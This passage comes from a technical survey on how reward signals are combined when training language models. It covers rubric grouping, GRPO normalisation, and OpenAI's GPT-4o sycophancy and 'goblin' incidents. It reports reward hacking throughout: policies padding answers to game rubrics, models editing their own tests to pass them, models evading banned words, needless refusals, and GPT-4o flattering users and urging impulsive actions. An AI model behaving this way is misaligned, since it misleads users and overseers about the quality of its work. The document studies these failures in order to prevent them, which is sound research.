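where I_k is the set of criteria in group k and W_k is their total weight. A group earns its weight only if the reply satisfies every criterion in it. Each group also has a *failure clause*, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's credit. In practice, the model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge returns one verdict on it.

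The bicarbonate example shows what grouping can and cannot repair. Suppose one group contains the three criteria that the cautious answer meets and another contains the remaining four. With a strict judge, the full-dose answer now earns 0 instead of 0.32, while the cautious answer keeps its 0.49. With a lenient judge, the full-dose answer still earns 0.51, because it passes everything in the group about the calculation. A failure clause against recommending the full dose would correct this if the judge applied it. (RLR3's gate would give both answers nothing, since each misses an essential criterion.)

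The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, trained on medical prompts, with three runs per method. The *rubric score* in the table measures how well replies meet HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. *Appropriateness* measures how well they meet separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

| Reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
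|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training with the weighted sum raised the rubric score but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while ProRubric's policy wrote about half as much and met both. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the method of combining verdicts matters. But all-or-nothing groups aren't essential, since a single overall score and a version of ProRubric with partial credit both did as well as ProRubric.

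Another experiment supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics left things out. They added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the reply to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as ProRubric did, and it raised ProRubric's result to 43.1. The new criterion measures almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some of the gain was to be expected. The omissions and the weighted sum both seem to lower appropriateness, and fixing one leaves room to gain from fixing the other.

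ProRubric's policy still gave less appropriate medical answers than the untrained model, as did every other medical policy in the study that had learned much from a rubric reward. Points still add up across groups, so extra material still raises the score. Supervised fine-tuning avoided the loss in appropriateness. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on ready-made answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and the HealthBench rubric score was about the same as ProRubric's. The fine-tuned model's scores fell more on tests outside its training tasks, including by 5.7 points on a medical licensing exam. The researchers used the rubric only to filter finished answers, as DeepSeek-V3 was used for R1, which gives a model less chance to exploit the judge.

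## Two OpenAI incidents with learned reward signals

The evidence about rubric judges comes from models trained for experiments, but OpenAI has described two cases in which reward signals changed ChatGPT itself in unintended ways. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter people and side with them too readily. From November 2025, a series of models put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI openly admits its mistakes but doesn't give the reward weights or describe retraining a model without the suspect signal. It has fairly direct evidence for its explanation of the goblins, but its explanation of the GPT-4o update is closer to an informed guess.

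### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its updates with several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

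Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had held sycophancy in check. It does not say what that signal measured. In a weighted sum, adding a new term can reduce the influence of an old one even if the old one is unchanged. User feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The feedback was still informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people give it soon after reading a reply. A user who is praised for planning to resign that evening may be pleased at first and regret it a month later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the change to too much focus on short-term feedback.

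The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked it. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

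OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses, and patterns of use. The test was a poor check on the new reward because a model trained to earn users' approval should do well when users rate it. OpenAI launched the update based on these results and later said this was the wrong call.

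The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, even on qualitative evidence alone. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some updates on volunteers first.

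OpenAI also changed the reward for GPT-5, scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). In offline tests, the sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. In the card, OpenAI does not describe the scorer or say whether the same one produced both the reward and the test results. If so, the figures may overstate the improvement, as they may have for rule-based rewards.

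### The goblins

After the rollback, OpenAI also promised users a choice of default personalities. It later offered one called "Nerdy", whose system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". A separate reward encouraged this style during reinforcement learning. A learned model presumably scored it, since a programmatic checker could hardly recognise playfulness.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

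The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as any other response.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. A reward unaffected by the words would have done so in roughly half.

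OpenAI does not say how large the difference in scores was, but training can amplify a small one. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed people pairs of scientific abstracts in which one version had more of the words that a Llama model overuses. People chose that version 52.4 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward argue that such slight preferences become entrenched in a model's vocabulary when scaled up over many comparisons.

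### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The rate without the prompt could still be much lower, because a proportional rise from a low base adds few such words.

The habit could then also spread through reused training data. Developers often use a trained model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did for R1. If the reward has favoured playful responses and some of those mention goblins, the examples will too. A model trained on them becomes more likely to use the word, including in rollouts that may supply the next set of examples. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It did not estimate how much of the spread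 came from this loop and how much from the reinforcement learning itself.

An experiment inspired by the incident suggests why it would matter which prompt the reused examples were trained under. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small models on responses that always mentioned goblins. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of responses under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under others. In a separate test, after training under a persona called Playful Mentor, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that persona than under the other prompts, so most of the habit stayed with the persona. Goblin examples used under an ordinary prompt might therefore spread the habit further than the same examples used under Nerdy. These models learned from demonstrations rather than from a reward,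 so the comparison with OpenAI's case is loose.

Zhao and colleagues also contained the habit by adding a penalty for changing how the model responded without a system prompt. With the penalty, Qwen3-4B still mentioned goblins in 61.0 per cent of responses under the training prompt, but in only 4.5 per cent under the others. A developer could use this method without knowing which habit would spread.

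In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, the company had to rely on an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Code can detect mentions of creatures, but deciding whether they are relevant to a query takes judgement.

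### Balance between signals and preference within one

OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to the balance among several reward signals, each of which had seemed useful. Examining the signals one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem, since earlier tests of individual changes had found nothing wrong. Developers would have had to test the combined model for sycophancy. The goblins, by contrast, came from a preference inside one signal, and OpenAI could find it by comparing that signal's scores for similar outputs.

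The distinction is imperfect, because user feedback has its own bias towards agreeable replies. But OpenAI had reason to expect that bias, having discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, whereas nobody seems to have suspected that a reward for nerdiness would favour mentions of goblins.

A goblin metaphor is also less clearly an error than the false credits that rubric judges gave. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The problem was how often the word appeared across millions of conversations, which a scorer that reads one response at a time cannot measure.

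### Finding the word to count

Once somebody has named a word, a program can count it perfectly. In November 2025, OpenAI counted "goblin" because a researcher had noticed it. Code can also suggest candidates by comparing the frequencies of all words in two collections of text. In Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, the measure for a word or phrase p is

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

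where the two frequencies come from a model's writing and from human writing. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by the model Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common as in human text.

Juzek and Ward instead compared a Llama model from before preference training with the version released afterwards. They found 814 words that the later version used significantly more, including "nuanced", which had risen by more than 8,000 per cent. A program can rank these words, but a person still has to decide which ones are faults. The list also included "radar", for example, which raters are unlikely to have encouraged. OpenAI had the same difficulty with the names of creatures. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

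The choice of texts to compare matters as much as the counting. The 175 per cent rise in "goblin" between releases might not have stood out on a list like Juzek and Ward's, where even the twentieth-largest increase was almost 1,500 per cent. Comparing Nerdy responses with all the others would have shown a 78-fold difference and put "goblin" much nearer the top, among words that the personality was supposed to encourage.

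### Why sycophancy is harder to count

Code can check one kind of sycophancy under controlled conditions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as a model repeating a user's false claim when it answers a neutral version of the question correctly. If a user insists that 7 × 8 is 54, a program can compare the model's answer with both 54 and 56. The comparison requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for a decision to resign or a quarrel with a sister.

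Praise has no such key, and the same words can be fair or excessive. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, give the example of warm congratulations for simple arithmetic, which suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. Their metric first estimates how much praise the situation warrants. For one type of praise, the calculation is

$$W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_\Delta (V - E)\big), \qquad X = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

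where V is the quality of the user's contribution, E is the quality one would expect from that user, P is the amount of praise in the reply and X is the excess. The constants α, β₀ and β_Δ come from human judgements, and σ is the logistic function used earlier for reward models.

Suppose α is 1, β₀ is −1 and β_Δ is 3. Both users answer correctly, so V is 1. If E is 0.3 for the child and 0.95 for the engineer, the warranted praise is 0.75 for the child and 0.30 for the engineer. A reply with praise of 0.7 is then acceptable for the child but exceeds the warranted praise for the engineer by 0.40.

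Code does the arithmetic, but a language model has to find the praise and rate its strength. The metric ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one 91.9 per cent of the time, compared with 70.0 per cent when GPT-5.4 judged the replies directly. However, the researchers fitted the metric to their own labels, and two experienced teachers agreed with those labels only moderately.

Excessive praise was also rarest in subjects where answer keys are easiest to find. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 0.3 per cent of responses to chemistry questions and 41.9 per cent of responses to moral questions. A test suite built around questions that code can mark would have missed most of this praise.

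### Code as a monitor and code as a reward

A developer can use the same word count as a *monitor* or as a *reward*. A monitor reports a rate across the model's outputs for people to investigate, while a reward changes the model at every update. A word count that is too crude to use as a reward can still work well as a monitor.

OpenAI could have tracked the share of GPT-4o's replies that open by praising the user. This measure would have missed subtle flattery and included some praise that users deserved. But a sharp rise between versions would still have supported the testers who felt that something was off, and checking a false alarm would have taken someone an afternoon of reading.

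If training had penalised those openings, the policy could have moved the flattery to the second sentence. The count would then have fallen to zero even if users saw as much flattery as before. A penalty on "goblin" has the same weakness, since the model could switch to "imp". Paech and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models evaded banned words by using small spelling changes and closely related forms. Penalising "goblin" would also lower the reward for a good answer about Tolkien. If the Nerdy reward stayed in place, it would keep favouring creatures the penalty didn't cover.

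Suppressing words can damage the rest of a model's writing too. Paech and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train Gemma to avoid lists of 2,000 to 8,000 overused patterns. This removed 80 to 82 per cent of them but lowered writing quality by 6 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. A method that adjusted only the token at which each pattern began removed 83 to 92 per cent and kept quality within 1 per cent of its original level. Banning a dozen creatures would presumably do less harm than banning thousands of patterns, whichever method the developer chose.

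OpenAI used the words in its audit to find the reward responsible, then removed that reward. This addressed the cause, including its effect on mentions of creatures that nobody had counted. Filtering the training data with word lists was less precise, but it did not reward the policy for finding substitutes.

A monitor can also lose its value if developers keep adjusting a model until the monitor stops flagging it, because they are then selecting for fewer flags. This pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning. When developers turn a measure into a reward, as OpenAI did with its sycophancy score for GPT-5, they need a different measure to check whether the behaviour has improved.

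## How the combination rule directs training

OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on the balance among several reward signals but did not publish the rule that combined them. Changing this rule can change what a model learns even when every scorer stays the same. Developers have mostly used four kinds of rule. DeepSeek assigned different kinds of tasks to different scorers, while OpenAI's rule-based rewards and most rubrics add up weighted scores. RLR3 and the repair for format training use a gate, and HERO keeps a reward model's scores within limits set by the checker's verdicts.

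### Four rollouts under three rules

When each task has its own scorer, a checker and a learned scorer never grade the same response, so they can't conflict. The other three rules combine both scores, so they also determine the reward when the scores disagree. Suppose a prompt has four rollouts with these (checker, learned) scores: (1, 0.2), (1, 0.8), (0, 0.9) and (0, 0.1). If v is the checker's verdict, s is the learned score and w is its weight, a weighted sum gives v + ws. A simple gate gives v(1 + ws), so the learned score counts only if the response passes the checker. The last column uses HERO's narrow ranges around 0 and 1.

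| Rollout | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 3 | Gate, w = 3 | Confined scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| (1, 0.8) | 1.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.05 |
| (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.05 |

With a weight of 3, the weighted sum ranks the failing response (0, 0.9) above the passing response (1, 0.2). GRPO then gives the failing response an advantage of 0.60 and the passing one −0.34, so training makes the failing response more likely and the passing one less likely. The gate prevents this because it results in an advantage of 0.25 for (1, 0.2) and −0.89 for each failing response.

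The order of these two responses flips once w exceeds 1/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 1.43. If learned scores lie between 0 and 1, any weight below 1 keeps every pass above every failure. Most reward models don't limit their scores this way, so a weight that is safe at the start of training may not stay safe, as with OpenAI's fitted weights.

Confining the reward model's scores keeps passes ranked above failures, however large the raw scores grow. It also limits the damage when the reward model ranks badly. In 13.7 per cent of the groups that Tao and colleagues examined, the reward model was close to chance at telling passes from failures. A weighted sum would have let those rankings count against the checker's verdicts.

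Letting a learned scorer overrule the checker is sometimes right, though. If (0, 0.9) is a correct answer that the checker couldn't parse, then of the rules in the table, only the sum with a weight of 3 encourages it. Gates and confined scores suit checkers that rarely reject good responses.

### What a gate protects

The gate in the table gives every passing response at least 1. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the checker's verdict by a learned score, so a passing response can earn less than 1. The score comes from a *discriminator*, a model trained to tell the policy's outputs from example solutions. Under this rule, the four rollouts would earn 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0. Training would discourage (1, 0.2), even though it passes, because its reward is below the average of 0.25.

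This effective veto is useful when the checker accepts wrong answers. On Countdown-Code, where a model can edit its own tests, a cheating response might have a verdict of 1 and a learned score near 0. Adding the two would give it a reward of about 1, more than the 0.9 for an honest failure with a verdict of 0 and a learned score of 0.9. Multiplying them would give the cheating response a reward close to 0. Damani and colleagues found that training on the product raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, with cheating at 1 per cent. Training on the checker alone led to cheating in more than 96 per cent of responses at each of three drift-penalty settings.

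The sum did much worse than the product in that experiment but about as well on a bug-fixing task, where the discriminator gave higher scores to small edits that could also pass the tests. Cheating rose around step 30, then fell, probably because the discriminator kept training throughout and had learned to recognise it. With a fixed scorer, cheating might not have fallen.

Multiplying the checker's pass-or-fail result by the learned score can lead training to favour a policy that fails more often. The average reward is the pass rate times the average learned score of the passing responses. A policy that passes 90 per cent of the time with an average score of 0.4 therefore has an average reward of 0.36, while one that passes 60 per cent of the time with an average score of 0.7 has 0.42. If each passing response instead receives a floor of 1 plus its learned score with a weight of 1, the averages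 are 1.26 and 1.02, and training favours the more reliable policy.

Damani and colleagues also point out that the learned part must be positive, because otherwise passing more often can lower the reward. Reward models can return negative scores, so a developer has to rescale them first. If no rollout passes, a gate gives every rollout zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

### When the checker's verdicts tie

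GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effect of all these rules. Let the reward be R_i = v_i + λs_i, where λ is a small weight on the learned score. If every rollout passes, the verdicts equal their own mean and drop out. With ε as the small constant that prevents division by zero, and s̄ and σ_s as the mean and standard deviation of the learned scores,

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\sigma_s + \epsilon} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s + \epsilon/\lambda} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

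The weight λ cancels unless it is so small that λσ_s is comparable to ε. The same happens under a weighted sum when every rollout fails. In a mixed group, the differences between verdicts remain in both the numerator and the denominator, so λ still affects the advantages. The table gives GRPO's advantages for the original four rollouts and for four passing rollouts with the same learned scores.

| λ | Two pass, two fail | All four pass |
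|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99, 1.01, −0.99, −1.01 | −0.85, 0.85, 1.13, −1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.94, 1.06, −0.92, −1.08 | −0.85, 0.85, 1.13, −1.13 |
| 1 | 0.33, 1.31, −0.16, −1.47 | −0.85, 0.85, 1.13, −1.13 |

When λ is 0.01, the learned scorer acts as a tie-breaker between responses that the checker scores equally. But if all the responses in a group tie, GRPO's normalisation scales up their small differences in learned score, so these affect training as much as a difference between right and wrong answers.

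Ties in the checker's verdicts also become more common as training succeeds. If each of G rollouts passes independently with probability p, the chance that all of them get the same verdict is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, this is under 1 per cent at a pass rate of 50 per cent, 43 per cent at 90 per cent, and 92 per cent at 99 per cent. At that last rate, the learned scorer alone determines the direction of most groups' updates. Discarding tied prompts, as the DAPO team did, prevents this only if the filter uses the checker's verdicts, because the learned scores make the total rewards differ even when the verdicts tie.

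With a gate, the learned scorer controls training when every rollout passes but not when every rollout fails. With HERO's ranges, it controls training in both cases, so it mattered that the team had turned off the division. For the four passing rollouts, the largest advantage under HERO's ranges is 0.05 without the division and 1.13 with it.

Gwak and Ritter (2026) derived the cancellation for their method in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. The method rewards agreement with the majority answer and adds at most 0.05 for properties of the model's token probabilities. They note that all the responses in a group can agree on a wrong answer. Even so, the added scores raised a small Qwen model's average on four maths and science benchmarks by about two percentage points. To test whether such scores are informative, they suggest shuffling them among the agreeing responses in each group.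 If training works as well with shuffled scores, the gain came from variation in the scores and not from what they measure.

Other evidence on tied groups is mixed. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training agents, derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's updates that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. If nothing else changes, halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound. *VeriGate* (2026) nevertheless uses a learned scorer of reasoning steps only where the checker gives no signal, and reports much less gaming than when the learned score supplied the whole reward. Restricting a learned scorer to ties limits how often the policy trains against it, but not how strongly the policy is optimized against it in those cases.

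### Weights that have no effect

Standard GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt's group, which cancels any weight applied to the whole group. This would have made HERO's per-prompt weights useless, and it also affects developers who separate tasks. Halving the reward for essays does not halve its influence relative to maths. To change that influence, the developer has to change the number of prompts or steps, as DeepSeek did when it limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps, or weight the advantages after the rescaling.

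The division also favours some prompts over others. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean without dividing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, for a large group with pass rate p, GRPO weights a small improvement by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

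compared with a constant 1 for Dr. GRPO. The weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50 per cent and about 10 at 99 per cent. A checker that the policy almost always satisfies can therefore still push hard against the rare failure. Once the failures in a group disappear, that push stops and any learned score takes over.

Without the division, a small λ stays small in every group. Whether dropping the division helps overall seems to depend on the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports an average improvement of 0.06 in how faithfully a Llama model expressed its uncertainty. An experiment at Nvidia with two rewards had a much worse result.

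### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, ran that experiment to test an alternative to summing the rewards first. Suppose two rollouts face two pass-or-fail requirements. If one rollout meets neither, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it meets one requirement or both, because the division rescales either gap. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalises each reward within the group before adding:

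$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

where r_{k,i} is rollout i's score on reward k. A rollout that meets both requirements now gets twice the advantage of one that meets a single requirement. GDPO then normalises the results again across the whole batch of prompts, to stop the advantages growing as developers add rewards.

The method does not recover every distinction. If three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites. With equal weights they cancel, so every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues say that the advantages in this case are non-zero.

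GDPO's main benefit when combining a checker with a learned scorer is that the weights still control how much each score contributes to the advantage. In the earlier example, a learned score with a weight of 0.1 contributes at most 0.11 to any advantage, whether the group is mixed or all four rollouts pass. Normalisation across the batch weakens this benefit late in training, because if nearly every group in the batch ties on the checker, dividing by the batch's standard deviation scales the learned score up again.

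GDPO also doesn't replace a gate. With equal weights, the passing rollout (1, 0.2) gets 0.15 and the failing rollout (0, 0.9) gets 0.13, and any larger weight on the learned score reverses their order. Noise remains a problem because GDPO scales a trivial difference between learned scores to the same size as a large one.

In the tool-calling experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to call software tools in a required format. The table gives averages over five runs.

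| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The failure without the division may have come from the rewards' different scales. Correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so differences in correctness could outweigh differences in format. *Decomposer* (2026), a system that turns symbolic music into programs, adopted GDPO because of this risk.

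A second experiment compared weights with a gate. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model distilled from R1, trained on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Length was much easier to satisfy, and in similar runs with a smaller model both GRPO and GDPO almost maximised it within 100 steps while accuracy dipped. Cutting its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit. Only at 0.25 was there a clear effect. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, as these results on the AIME show:

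| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct responses | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short, correct responses | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Code computed every reward in these experiments, so they don't test how GDPO handles a learned scorer's errors. They do suggest that a gate should make the easy reward depend on the hard one. In format training, meeting the constraint is often easy and answering the request well is hard, yet the gate that Pyatkin and colleagues used made the reward model's bonus depend on the format check. The reverse gate would give credit for format only to replies whose reward model score reached a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.5, only (1, 0.8) would earn anything. But a good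 reply that the reward model scored below the mark would get no credit for its format either.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts long before RLVR. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked why firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. They answered that most jobs include several tasks, and paying for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest.

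In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one, at a private cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer gains B(t₁, t₂) but observes only t₁ plus random noise with variance σ². The wage is a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured output. The worker knows the contract, chooses the effort that suits them best, and dislikes risk to a degree r. The best rate for the employer and worker together is

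$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the cost of extra effort on a task rises with effort on that task, and C₁₂ measures how fast it rises with effort on the other task. The formula assumes that wages are linear in output, the noise is normally distributed, and the worker puts some effort into both tasks.

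Suppose B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. The numerator is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the best incentive is zero, even if the measure is noiseless. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more for measured output, because the unmeasured task benefits too.

Training on format constraints resembles the first case, with constraints as the measured task and useful answers as the unmeasured one. The second case also has parallels. For example, the model's writing score rose slightly when Weng and colleagues added checkers to their rubric scores.

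The analogy fails in several respects. A policy earns no wage and dislikes neither effort nor risk. Norms compete during training because they share the policy's parameters and the limited space in a response. A worker who reads the contract can respond at once, but a policy can learn only from responses it samples. The basic model also has no counterpart to a program that passes its tests without solving the problem, because the worker can raise measured output only by doing the measured task. Noise is harmful in the model because workers dislike risk, but in training it may average out unless GRPO magnifies it in tied groups.

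These differences affect the remedies. Holmstrom and Milgrom would weaken the incentive on the measured task. Under GRPO, a developer can't do this by shrinking the checker's reward when it is the only reward, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the change. Stopping training earlier or using fewer checker-scored prompts would weaken it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. DeepSeek similarly trains separate specialist models, though it later distils them into one.

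### Proxies that omit attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) reaches a harsher conclusion by assuming that optimisation continues as far as it can. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. A machine optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes and increases whenever one of the included attributes improves. By the first theorem, if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, lowering it would free resources to improve an included attribute and raise the proxy further. By the second theorem, if that lowest value is bad enough, people end up worse off than any given level.

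Suppose the reward grew with every mention of "small claims court". Under the tenant's 60-word limit, the reply with the highest reward would repeat the phrase 20 times, because any advice would take up space that another mention could use.

A real checker for the phrase, however, gives no extra reward after the first mention. The theorem assumes a proxy that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to pass-or-fail checks. It better fits an unbounded reward model, and it nearly fits a long rubric whose criteria mostly reward adding material. Training on pass-or-fail checks can still remove qualities that are not scored, as code-only format training did, perhaps because empty replies pass more reliably than full ones.

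The theorem also describes the end point of optimisation, and developers usually stop long before reaching it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also changes the objective, since it indirectly protects whatever qualities that model had. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting people update the proxy over time, which is close to what Moonshot did when it kept retraining Kimi K2's critic.

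### Over-optimised reward models

How soon a proxy stops being useful is an empirical question. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave an influential answer in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, two formulas fitted the gold score:

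$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The first formula applies to picking the highest-scoring of n responses and the second to reinforcement learning, each with its own α and β. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. In the reinforcement learning runs, a drift penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

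Later work has found the same rise and fall with rubric judges, but the type of problem matters as well as distance from the starting model. The maths reward model that Tao and colleagues used caused a collapse on hard-to-verify problems but not on easy-to-verify ones. Mixing the two only delayed the collapse, with accuracy reaching about 80 per cent at step 100 and falling almost to zero by step 150. The reward model was trained on problems with checkable answers, so it was probably least reliable on the hard-to-verify ones.

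Gao and colleagues' gold standard was itself a learned model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) instead uses tasks where the exact reward of every rollout is available, and trains policies on imperfect scorers like those developers build. One scorer tested whether the reasons a policy cited were sufficient. Training on it produced a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repeated run, and the difference was significant in most. The policy padded its answers, which didn't show up in an overall accuracy measure. A checker that omits part of the task can therefore cause over-optimisation, as can a reward model fitted to human preferences.

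### The cases side by side

The table sets out the eight cases. "Gaming" includes behaviour that raised the reward without any sign that the model intended to cheat.

| Case | Who scores what | Combination rule | Observed gaming | Unscored norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards (Mu and colleagues) | Language model: 21 propositions. Reward model: helpfulness | Weighted sum with fitted weights | Needless refusals when the grader was weak | Anything outside the propositions that the reward model misses |
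| DeepSeek-R1 | Code: answers, format, language. Reward models: helpfulness, harmlessness | Separate tasks, with sums inside each | Helpfulness reward rose while coding fell; cause unclear | Soundness of the reasoning; quality of explanations in maths |
| Requirements sent to code or a model (VerIF, checklists, RLR3) | Code: mostly length, keywords and exact values. Judge: tone and content | Average or weighted sum; gate in RLR3 | Overviews in place of answers, with checklists | Requirements missing from the list |
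| Format constraints (Pyatkin and colleagues) | Code: constraints. Reward model, in the repair: general quality | Sum of checks; gate in the repair | Repeated keywords and empty replies | Whether the reply answers the request, before the repair |
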